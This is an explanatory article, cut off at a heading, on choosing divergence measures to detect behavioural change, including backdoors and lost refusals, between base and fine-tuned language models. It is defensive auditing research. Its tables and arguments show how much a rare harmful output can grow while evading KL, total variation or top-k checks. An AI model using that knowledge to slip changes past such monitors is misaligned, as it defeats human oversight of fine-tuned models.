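# Choosing divergence measures to find behavioural change between base and fine-tuned language models

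## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version: what is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses them to generate new text. Developers rarely build one from scratch for each use. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuned model tends to differ from the original both in the way they intended and in other ways. A divergence measure quantifies the difference between two sets of probabilities. Developers use these measures to check a new version of an assistant before release. Auditors can apply them to models that someone else has modified, and customers can use them to check whether a commercial service still runs the same model as last month.

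Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it was already a finished assistant. The tuned model is the same model after that fine-tuning.

### From a prompt to a probability

Take the prompt "Put your savings in". Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. These lists are long. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give a figure of 151,643 tokens for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. For every token on the list the network computes a score, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

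p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that users can often adjust. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. The log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities at T = 1. To generate text by sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process until it draws a marker for the end of the response. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time.

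Now suppose that someone fine-tunes an assistant on reckless financial advice. Training adjusts the weights, the internal numbers from which the network computes its logits, so it can move every probability after every prompt. With invented figures, and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens, the change after "Put your savings in" might look like this:

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
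| a | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| bonds | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| crypto | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The drift away from filler words is realistic. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares first-token predictions and reports that pre-trained models tend to give more probability to words such as "the" and "a", while fine-tuned models shift probability towards more relevant words. The change an auditor would want to catch is the move to "crypto". The log-probability ratio for "crypto", which is the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the base probability, is ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3.

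### The measures

Here p(v) is the base model's probability of token v, q(v) is the tuned model's, and every sum runs over the vocabulary. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can be computed in two directions, which generally give different values.

KL(tuned||base) = Σ q(v) ln( q(v) / p(v) )

This is the average log-probability ratio over tokens drawn from the tuned model, so it weighs most what the tuned model now produces. In the example it comes to 0.83. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

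KL(base||tuned) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

This direction averages under the base model, so it gives the most weight to tokens the base model was likely to produce. It comes to 0.50, and the "crypto" term in the sum is negative, at −0.12. The change shows up in this direction only because the other three tokens lost probability to "crypto". Which direction is called "forward" and which "reverse" varies between papers, so it is safer to write out the names of the models.

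The right direction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied models shrunk to save memory, and averaged under the original model to measure how far compression disturbs the original's choices. Someone looking for new and unwanted outputs has more reason to average under the tuned model.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice. It compares each model with their equal mixture, m(v) = ½ p(v) + ½ q(v), and averages the two results:

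JS = ½ KL(base||m) + ½ KL(tuned||m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence here is 0.14. Its value stays the same if the models are swapped, and it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) preferred it to KL in *Sparse but Critical* for both reasons, and because it stays well defined when one model gives zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability under the other. This happens often once software has removed the less likely tokens.

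Total variation is the simplest to interpret:

TV = ½ Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

Total variation (TV) equals the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example, the event is "the next token is crypto", and the change is 0.45. Price and colleagues also relate TV to guessing which model produced a single output. If the output is equally likely to come from either model, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 27.5% here.

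Top-k overlap ignores the sizes of the probabilities and looks only at the two lists of the k most probable tokens:

overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k

For k = 2, the lists are "a, the" and "crypto, a", so the overlap is one half. For k = 1, the overlap is zero because the leading token has changed. The flip rate is the share of positions in a text where the leading token changes.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, with each movement weighted by a distance set for that pair of outcomes. An evaluator can therefore count a shift from "bonds" to "shares" as smaller than a shift from "bonds" to "crypto", which none of the formulas above allow. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of samples came from the same distribution.

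The calculations so far give 0.83, 0.50, 0.14 and 0.45 for the same pair of distributions. In *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of distances used in statistics and probability, Gibbs and Su (2002) warned that how fast distributions converge can depend strongly on the metric. A reported divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and in which direction.

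### Whether, how much, and where

An evaluator may want to know whether anything has changed, how large the change is, or which prompts, positions and tokens it affects. A tool that works very well for one of these questions can be useless for another.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, show that a simple test can detect whether a model has changed. They repeatedly send the model the single letter "x", record the log-probabilities for the first token of each reply, and run a two-sample test on the averages. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it does not show what the fine-tuning did and is not designed to distinguish fine-tuning from other changes, such as a change of hardware. KL divergence or total variation, averaged over many prompts, measures how large the change is. However, this average is a poor guide to danger, because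 a harmful change may affect very little of the text.

The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. Milder cases can also be hard to detect. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and compared its responses with the base model's on ordinary user prompts. A language model judged that the description "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice applied on 3.4% of held-out prompts, while "shorter and more concise" applied on 82.6%. Average response length had fallen from about 496 tokens to 68. Any overall score for this pair of models would mostly reflect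 the shorter responses.

If the "crypto" shift occurred at one position in ten thousand and nothing else changed, the average KL(tuned||base) would be 0.00008. Finding the shift requires keeping the value for each position and looking at the largest ones.

### Choices that come before any measure

The choice of prompts arguably matters more than the choice of formula. In a second experiment, Kempf and colleagues used a Google Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The behaviour appears with prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but both of the comparison methods under study missed it because of the prompt set. An automatic rater judged only 57 of the 1,000 real user prompts well suited to bringing out the assumption. Even on those 57, with 200 responses per prompt from each model, the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of responses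 and no more often in the tuned model than in the base model, so the sampled text gave a measure almost nothing to detect.

Both models make their predictions on a reference text, which can come from either model or from neither. Felicio mostly had the original model generate it by greedy decoding. Meng and colleagues used the tuned model's responses to see how the base model would have to change to produce the same text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used ordinary web pages because they assumed no knowledge of what the fine-tuning had been about. For models whose behaviour depended on the language of the query, a multilingual collection brought out behaviours that their usual text did not.

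Each choice of text can miss some behavioural changes. Text from the base model can reveal where the tuned model would have started to produce something new, but not how it would have continued. Text from the tuned model includes that continuation, but may omit things that only the base model would have produced, such as a refusal. Web text favours neither model, but may differ greatly from real user conversations.

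Teacher forcing runs both models over the same fixed text. At each position the models receive identical preceding tokens, so any difference between their predictions comes from the models. They must also share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which fine-tuning usually leaves unchanged. In free generation, each model continues from its own output. After the first token on which they differ, their contexts differ too, and a position-by-position comparison is no longer meaningful. However, free generation shows the response a user would have read. Teacher forcing can register a large shift at a position where either token would have led to the same answer, or a small shift that would have led to a completely different response.

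### From one token to a whole response

So far the distributions have covered a single next token. One can also treat the whole response as the outcome and compare the probabilities that the two models give to complete texts. Nobody can compute this KL divergence exactly in the general case, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain, because the sum would run over infinitely many possible strings. What rescues the calculation is the chain rule:

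KL(tuned||base) for whole responses = E( KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ )

KLₜ is KL(tuned||base) between the two next-token distributions at position t, given the tokens before it. E is the average over responses sampled from the tuned model, and n is the length of the response. The rule holds because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add. Amini and colleagues use the rule to estimate the divergence. They sample responses from the first-named model (here, the tuned one), compute the exact KL divergence over the vocabulary at each position, add up the results for each response, and average over responses and then over prompts.

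*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the text has to come from the tuned model if the divergence is KL(tuned||base). For KL(base||tuned), it has to come from the base model. A sum over web pages or greedily decoded text may describe those texts well, but it does not estimate the whole-response divergence. Many papers also divide by the number of positions, as Felicio does, so a total of 50 nats over 500 tokens is reported as a mean of 0.1 nats per token.

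Total variation has no chain rule like the one for KL divergence. It never exceeds 1, but a shift of 0.45 at each of five positions would add up to 2.25. The sum of the per-position values, averaged over sampled text, gives only an upper limit on the total variation between complete responses. Price and colleagues therefore estimate total variation directly from complete responses. They sample from one model, divide the other model's probability for each response by the first model's, and average one minus that ratio, counting zero whenever the ratio is above one. They also think the chain rule largely explains why KL divergence became the default among practitioners.

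### What the evaluator can see

All of these formulas require token probabilities. Anyone with the model's weights can compute them, because one run of the network yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Commercial services provide less access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. A later survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a maximum of 20 tokens for Google's Gemini and 5 for Alibaba's own Qwen service.

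A short list of the most probable tokens can be enough to measure the overall size of a change, but it can miss changes in particular words. Felicio compared a model with its compressed copy, keeping the 64 most probable tokens and lumping the remainder together. KL divergence over the full vocabulary was typically only 0.3% larger. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked a list of words associated with refusing a request. When it discarded everything outside the top 20 tokens at each step, only 2–3% of the refusal words remained. A service that returns only a short list may therefore leave out the probabilities an auditor needs to tell whether a model has become slightly less likely to refuse.

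Some services return only text. The evaluator can still estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests, though this takes many more requests. Two-sample tests and comparisons of finished responses also work with text alone.

Chauvin and colleagues sent identical requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the log-probabilities fluctuated throughout. Comparing a model with itself can therefore give a value above zero. This value is the noise floor, and a measured difference between two models must exceed it to count as a change.

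### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results about these measures are useful because they hold for any two distributions, but for the same reason they cannot establish which changes fine-tuning tends to make. Experiments can establish this. Researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and check which measure finds it. A standing objection is that changes in a narrowly trained model may be unrealistically easy to detect, and Kocher and colleagues dilute their training data with unrelated text to address this. Experiments on compressed models offer hundreds of controlled comparisons, but they concern changed token choices rather than the quality of answers, and compression, unlike fine-tuning, does not aim at any behaviour.

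Studies of models that developers trained for ordinary purposes avoid this artificiality, but Kempf and colleagues note that the truth about what changed is rarely available, so nobody can count what a method missed. Monitoring deployed services is the most realistic setting, but it supports the weakest conclusions. An alarm shows only that the outputs changed, and the operator still has to find out whether the cause was a fine-tune, an edited system prompt or new graphics cards.

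## Mathematical evidence: what each measure does with a rare token

Fine-tuning can make a model dangerous by raising the probability of a token that remains rare at each position. Suppose that it raises the probability of a harmful next token from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 and reduces the probabilities of all other tokens proportionally. If this happens at all 500 positions of a response, the chance that the harmful token appears at least once rises from 1 in 2,000 to 39%.

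Two other changes are useful for comparison. The first is a harmless swap between synonyms, in which the probability of "big" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of "large" rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The second is a lost refusal. The base model opens its reply with "Sorry" 5% of the time, and the tuned model does so 1 time in 1,000,000, with the probabilities of the other tokens rising in proportion.

The comparison also needs two more measures. The chi-square divergence relative to the base model squares each change in probability and divides it by the base probability:

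χ² = Σ ( q(v) − p(v) )² / p(v)

The largest log-probability ratio is the maximum absolute value of ln(q(v)/p(v)) over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where p is the base model and q is the tuned model.

| Measure | Harmful token gained | Synonyms swapped | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(tuned\|\|base) | 0.0059 | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| KL(base\|\|tuned) | 0.0010 | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
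| Jensen-Shannon | 0.00034 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Chi-square relative to base | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| Largest log-probability ratio | 6.9 | 0.41 | 10.8 |

By the first four measures, the synonym swap is a much bigger change than the harmful token, 14 times bigger by KL(tuned||base) and 200 times bigger by total variation. By chi-square and the largest ratio, the harmful token is the bigger change. Top-k overlap with a small k, such as 5, detects neither change, because the synonyms stay on both models' lists and the harmful token is on neither. With k = 1 it does worse, because it detects only the synonym swap, which changes the most likely token.

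### Why the order reverses

All of these measures except the largest ratio and top-k overlap are f-divergences. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares several f-divergences. Each one sums, over the vocabulary, the base probability p(v) of a token times a function of the ratio r = q(v)/p(v). The function is r ln r for KL(tuned||base), −ln r for KL(base||tuned), ½|r − 1| for total variation, and (r − 1)² for chi-square.

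The harmful token has r = 1,000, so these functions give about 6,900, −6.9, 500 and 998,000. Multiplying by the base probability of one in a million gives the token's contribution to each total, which is about 0.0069, −0.000007, 0.0005 and 1.0. Only chi-square grows fast enough with r to make up for the tiny base probability. Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly in proportion to r once r is large, so a token with a probability of 0.001 after fine-tuning can add at most about 0.00035, even if the base model gave it no probability.

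The choice of measure hardly matters for mild changes. When every ratio is close to 1, both KL divergences are about half of chi-square and Jensen-Shannon is about an eighth. The synonym swap nearly fits this pattern, which predicts KL divergences of 0.083 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.021 from its chi-square of 0.167. Chi-square is also the variance of the ratio r over tokens drawn from the base model. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this kind of link to justify controlling the ratio's variance in place of several divergences during training. A small chi-square guarantees a small KL(tuned||base), because that KL can never exceed ln(1 + χ²), but the harmful token shows that a small KL does not guarantee a small chi-square.

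Researchers sometimes choose total variation because it plays down rare outcomes. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) wanted a training objective that would not fit flawed examples in the data. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two in a toy experiment. Minimising KL stretched the curve to cover the smaller component, while minimising total variation left it on the larger one. This property is useful for training on noisy data but is a drawback in an audit, because the harmful token looks just like an outlier.

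### Direction and the lost refusal

The two directions of KL give the same value for the synonyms but differ by a factor of almost ten for the lost refusal. In KL(base||tuned), the term for "Sorry" is 0.05 × ln(50,000), or 0.54, and the other tokens' gains in probability bring the total down to 0.49. In KL(tuned||base), the same token has a weight of one in a million, so it contributes almost nothing. The total is 0.051, which comes from the slight growth of all the other tokens.

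This second value barely depends on how completely the refusal has disappeared. If the base model shows a behaviour with probability b and the tuned model never does, KL(tuned||base) is −ln(1 − b), which is 0.051 for b = 0.05, while KL(base||tuned) is infinite. Wen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in training. A small model trained to minimise KL averaged under its larger teacher spreads its probability widely, because the penalty for omitting anything the teacher produces has no limit. If the average is taken under the small model instead, the small model tends to concentrate on a few of the teacher's likely outputs and drop the others.

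Chi-square relative to the base model has the same weakness, with a value of 0.053. Dividing by the tuned probabilities instead would raise that value to 2,500 but shrink the harmful token's value from 1.0 to 0.001. Only the largest absolute ratio shows both changes at once. With any divergence, an auditor who cares about both new harms and lost safeguards has to compute both directions.

### What a small value guarantees

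Total variation is the largest change in any event's probability, so a small value limits the change for every event, including those nobody thought to test. Price and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation, in which a total variation of 0.01 means that someone could pair up the two models' outputs so that 99% of the pairs are identical, without changing either model's distribution. But total variation limits only the absolute change, so a value of 0.001 still allows an event's probability to rise a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

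KL also limits the change in any event, through a result called the data-processing inequality: merging outcomes can never increase the divergence. So one can merge all possible outputs into two, "harmful" and "not harmful", and compute the KL between those. If p and q now stand for the probability of a harmful output under the base and tuned models, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL(tuned||base)

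*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to derive bounds that hold for any kind of distribution. To apply the reduction, the evaluator needs only the overall KL and a rough estimate of how rare harmful outputs were before fine-tuning, not a list of those outputs.

People more often quote Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), but it gives a much looser bound for rare events. If KL(tuned||base) is 0.01 nats and an event has a base probability of one in a million, Pinsker's inequality allows the event's probability to rise to 7.1%. Solving the two-outcome inequality for q gives a maximum of 0.16%, which is 45 times lower. There is no formula for the solution, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that it can be found numerically and that the resulting bound is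 always at least as tight as Pinsker's.

Even this tighter limit is about 1,570 times the event's original probability. A KL of 0.001 nats still allows a 226-fold rise, and 0.0001 nats allows a 38-fold rise. A reported KL that seems negligible can therefore accompany a large relative increase in a rare harm.

Pinsker's inequality is uninformative from 2 nats upwards, because its upper bound on total variation is then at least 1, and total variation never exceeds 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) also gives the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, by which total variation is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). At 2 nats this bound is 0.93. At the tens of nats that a whole response can easily accumulate, it is so close to 1 that it is no practical help either.

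Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, while chi-square has no upper limit, so comparing the measures at the same numerical value would be unfair. It is fairer to set each measure's alarm just high enough to let the synonym swap pass, and then calculate how far the harmful token's probability could rise from one in a million without setting off the alarm.

| Measure | Alarm threshold | Highest undetected probability | Multiple of the original |
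|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 1 in 5 | 200,000 |
| KL(base\|\|tuned) | 0.081 | 1 in 13 | 78,000 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.020 | 1 in 18 | 57,000 |
| KL(tuned\|\|base) | 0.081 | 1 in 101 | 9,900 |
| Chi-square relative to base | 0.17 | 1 in 2,400 | 410 |
| Largest log-probability ratio | 0.41 | 1 in 670,000 | 1.5 |

KL(tuned||base) is the best of the commonly used measures for detecting a new harmful output, but it is still about 24 times more permissive than chi-square.

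Whether a thousandfold rise to 1 in 1,000 matters depends on how bad the output is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a theorem to this effect in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for models trained to earn a high reward while a penalty keeps KL(tuned||base) low. If rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are not very rare, a tuned model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing an output with an extreme reward, and the more extreme the reward, the less often the output has to occur. The theorem holds for any numerical score, including a measure of harm. If harm is heavy-tailed under the base model, with no limit on how bad a single output can be, a small KL does not limit average harm.

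The theorem does not necessarily predict what training will produce. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, in which case a small KL does limit the average reward. They also note that the worrying solutions are one family among many, and training may not find them. And KL(tuned||base) does become large when the output is improbable enough under the base model. In one of their calculations, a model gives 1% of its responses to a string whose log-probability under the original was about −1,340, and the KL is 13.35 nats. But that string is close to random characters. Fluent harmful text is far more probable, so giving it the same share of responses adds much less to the KL.

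Chi-square also has some practical support. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested several penalties against reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. Chi-square often worked better than KL across five test environments. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty growing linearly with the log-probability ratio while the chi-square penalty grows exponentially, which is the explanation above in different terms. The experiments concern steering a model during training, so they only indirectly support using chi-square as a detector.

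### Averaging over positions and prompts

Each example so far has covered a change at a single position, but evaluators usually report an average over many. Suppose they run both models over 1,000 prompts with 500 tokens of text each, or 500,000 positions in total. Fine-tuning has removed the refusal at the start of 10 responses and swapped synonyms at 5,000 positions (1%). The synonym swaps contribute 0.0008 nats to the average KL(base||tuned), while the removed refusals contribute 0.00001.

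The 99.9th percentile over positions still shows a synonym swap, because it leaves out only the top 500 positions and the 10 lost refusals are a small part of those. The maximum finds a lost refusal if the evaluator uses KL(base||tuned), but with KL(tuned||base), all 10 rank below all 5,000 synonym swaps. A better procedure is to take the largest KL(base||tuned) within each response and rank the prompts by that value. The lost refusals are then the top 1% of the list, which is short enough to read. If the change had instead been ten appearances of the harmful token, KL in either direction would have ranked them too low to find, and the evaluator would have needed the largest ratio.

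Summing the divergence over a response, instead of averaging it, avoids dividing by the response's length but still counts harmless changes. Over all 500 positions, the harmful token adds 3.0 nats of KL(tuned||base), while synonym swaps at 50 of them add 4.1. Total variation between whole responses saturates instead. Fifty independent synonym swaps bring it to about 0.85, which leaves little room for other changes to increase it. Price and colleagues describe this saturation as total variation's main weakness, and sensitivity to the tail as KL's complementary strength.

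An average can also mislead in the opposite way, when a few extreme positions dominate it. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 120 invented facts and tracked its loss, which is minus the log-probability of each correct token. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss rose by 60%, but the error rate on held-out questions rose by only about 3 percentage points and the median loss stayed near zero. A few correct tokens to which the model gave very low probabilities had pulled the mean up. This can happen because the loss has no upper limit. KL has no upper limit either, but Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation do, which limits how much a few positions can shift their averages.

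Guo and colleagues recommend reporting a few percentiles next to the mean, and found that the median was the best guide to accuracy. That advice suits someone choosing between versions of a model, but the median is a very poor summary for someone looking for a rare behaviour. The choice of percentile can also affect which of two models appears to have changed more. *Sparse but Critical* compares two reinforcement-learning runs on the same maths data and finds that the run with the tighter limit on each update altered fewer positions but had a stronger effect on the ones it altered most.

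### Treating the tail separately

Much of what researchers know about rare tokens comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Storing 150,000 probabilities for every position takes a lot of space, so developers often store individual probabilities for only the k most probable tokens. They either discard the rest, called the tail, and renormalise the k probabilities so that they sum to one, or they put the whole tail into a single bucket that counts as one extra token. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) gives formulas for both methods.

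The KL chain rule shows what each treatment loses. As *RELAY* (2026) sets out, the full divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(tuned||base) = KL of the two totals + h × KL within the top k + t × KL within the tail

Here h and t are the tuned model's total probabilities for the top k and for the tail, and the "KL of the two totals" compares how each model divides its probability between them. Renormalising keeps only the KL within the top k. Huang and Wei (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* that the bucket keeps everything except the final term, so its value never exceeds the full divergence.

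Suppose the base model's 20 most probable tokens hold 99% of the probability and the harmful token is in the remaining 1%. The renormalised KL is exactly zero, because the top 20 have kept their proportions. Merging the remaining tokens into one bucket gives a KL of only 0.00005, because nearly all of the full 0.0059 comes from differences between tokens inside the bucket. Felicio found that 64 tokens and a bucket captured almost the whole KL of compressed models, but this is no reassurance when the change is to one rare token.

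The KL within the tail, before multiplying by t, is 0.53 nats, more than six times the synonym swap's total. The synonym swap gives zero within the tail. An evaluator with full access to the probabilities can therefore make the harmful token stand out by reporting the three parts separately. *Don't Ignore the Tail* (Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin, 2026) uses a similar idea in a training method. It separates the teacher's top predictions from the rest and gives the tail more weight, because ordinary KL mostly rewards matching the teacher's most confident predictions. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) used an earlier version of this split, between a classifier's correct answer and all the wrong ones.

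Distillation also shows that a truncated measure can miss serious changes in a model. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved that a renormalised objective gives the student no direct signal about the tail's total probability. In their runs without an additional loss term, the student's tail probability drifted away from the teacher's. In one of Huang and Wei's experiments, with k = 16, the student's tail probability grew from almost zero to around 0.7, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from above 70% to below 20%. Adding the bucket prevented the growth. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports worse results without the bucket, even though the bucket contributes little to the total KL.

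These effects are not universal. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the choice of teacher and student mattered more than the truncation. When Guo and colleagues trained small story-writing models, a judge model gave its best ratings to the student that learned from only the teacher's top 5 tokens, which scored 2.06 out of 5 against 1.92 for the one that learned from the full distribution. Whether or not the tail matters for quality, a measure that discards it cannot be used to rule out a change there.

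### The price of using ratios

Ranking tokens by log-probability ratio easily finds the harmful token, but it ranks many irrelevant tokens just as high. Suppose a fragment of some unrelated script goes from a probability of one in a trillion to one in a billion. Its log-probability ratio is also 6.9, though users will almost never see it. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens contains many like it.

Much of this movement has causes other than fine-tuning. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one Qwen model with identical weights in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. The ratio between the two programs' probabilities fluctuated widely for improbable tokens, while total variation stayed stable. They conclude that training should limit total variation or KL rather than the ratio, and give the example of a token that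 rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 100, but very little probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, though its ratio is only 0.81.

Qi and colleagues' example closely resembles this section's harmful token, but they treat it as negligible. Their judgement and this section's can both be right. They study whether training collapses, and they traced collapses to the 0.5% or less of updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5, so the amount of probability moved is what matters for their purpose. The damage from a harmful instruction does not depend on how much probability moved elsewhere. The noisy ratios also contain some signal. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* finds the same scatter at improbable tokens and argues that these are the most informative ones for learning.

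Chi-square partly solves this problem. The fragment that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds only about 0.000001 to it, while the harmful token adds 1.0. But chi-square has no upper limit, and a token that rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to one in a million adds 1,000. One such token would outweigh everything else, and its rise may well be an artefact of rounding.

The simplest fix is to set a minimum probability and rank by ratio only the tokens that at least one model gives more than, for example, 1 in 100,000. This removes the junk and keeps both the harmful token and the lost refusal, but it misses anything rarer. A more principled option is the E-gamma divergence, a generalisation of total variation that appears in *On f-Divergences*. It is the largest value, over all events, of the tuned probability minus γ times the base probability. With γ = 1 it is total variation. With γ = 10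 it counts only outputs that have become more than ten times as likely, so the synonyms score exactly 0, the junk token 0.000000001 and the harmful token 0.00099. The lost refusal scores 0.05 when the two models are swapped.

For this problem, that seems a better compromise than any of the standard measures, but the value to detect is still about 0.001. Someone with the full probabilities can read it directly, whereas someone with only sampled text would have to draw about 1,000 tokens at that position to expect the harmful one once.

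## Mathematical evidence: sampling error and vocabulary size

The calculations above assume that the evaluator knows both models' probabilities exactly. An evaluator who has only sampled text must estimate them from counts, and sampling error in those counts makes identical models look different.

### A model compared with itself

Suppose two copies of one model choose among K equally likely next tokens. An evaluator draws N tokens from each copy, divides each token's count by N to estimate its probability, and computes the total variation between the two sets of estimates. The true total variation is zero, but chance makes the two counts differ a little for almost every token. Total variation adds up the absolute differences, so these errors cannot cancel.

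The gap between the two estimates for one token has a standard deviation of about √(2/(KN)). The average absolute size of a bell-shaped error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding this up over K tokens and halving it gives, when N is much larger than K,

expected total variation ≈ √( K / (πN) )

The same errors push up the other measures. For two nearly identical distributions, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are roughly proportional to the squared errors, which are never negative, and their expected values are about (K − 1)/N and (K − 1)/(4N). With N = 100,000, all three measures should be zero but come out as follows:

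| Possible tokens (K) | Total variation | KL, either direction | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.1 or infinite | 0.025 |

The harmful token in the previous section produced a total variation of 0.001. To bring the noise floor down to that level, the evaluator would need about 6.4 million samples from each model with 20 possible tokens, and 3.2 billion with 10,000.

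Repeating the experiment does not expose the problem. At N = 100,000, the estimated total variation has a standard deviation of only about 0.0013 between runs, so with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens every run gives roughly 0.18. An error bar based on the spread between runs would exclude the true value of zero. The evaluator has to measure the noise floor by comparing two samples of size N from the base model, or use a permutation test, which pools the two models' samples and splits them again at random. Subtracting the noise floor from the result is only a rough correction, because sampling error adds less to the estimate when the models differ.

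Real next-token probabilities are far from equal, which lowers the floor. If the probabilities of the 10,000 tokens are inversely proportional to their rank, the expected total variation is about 0.11 instead of 0.18. Unequal probabilities also make the error shrink more slowly, because larger samples contain more distinct words. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that the bias of Jensen-Shannon divergence scales with the number of distinct words in the sample divided by N, which for word frequencies falls more slowly than 1/N. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias in similar terms for two texts of different lengths.

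Unequal sample sizes can also distort a ranking. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) used KL divergence to compare the words that appear near a given word with the words in the corpus as a whole. Rarer words had higher KL values, largely because they had fewer occurrences to count. Similarly, if an auditor ranks prompts by KL estimated from counts, the prompts with the fewest samples could rank highest.

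### Tokens that never appear

Sampling error can also make the estimate of KL(tuned||base) infinite, which happens whenever a token appears in the tuned model's sample but not in the base model's. In the example with 10,000 equally likely tokens, this happens in about 36% of runs, even though the models are identical.

Larger samples make this rarer but never rule it out. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out that the chance of missing at least one possible token is above zero at every sample size, so the expected KL from the true distribution to the one estimated from counts is always infinite. Even if all tokens were equally likely, complete coverage would become likely only when N is well above K ln K, which is 1.8 million samples at a single position for Qwen's vocabulary.

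The usual remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count before dividing by N + K. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) shows that smoothing the counts for the second-named model raises the KL by at most (K − 1)/(N + 1) nats on average. With K = 10,000 tokens and N = 100,000 samples, this bound is 0.1 nats, or 17 times the harmful token's KL(tuned||base).

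Smoothing also hides large ratios. The harmful token would appear about 100 times in the tuned model's sample and probably never in the base model's. After smoothing, its probability seems to have risen about a hundredfold, although the true increase is a thousandfold. Price and colleagues object that smoothing has no accuracy guarantee that holds for every pair of models, and that someone has to choose how much smoothing to use. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite without smoothing.

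An evaluator with only text can reduce these errors by merging tokens into a few classes, such as "refusal" and "anything else". With two equally likely classes and 100,000 samples, the noise floor for total variation is 0.0018. But the evaluator has to know in advance which classes matter.

### How many queries total variation requires

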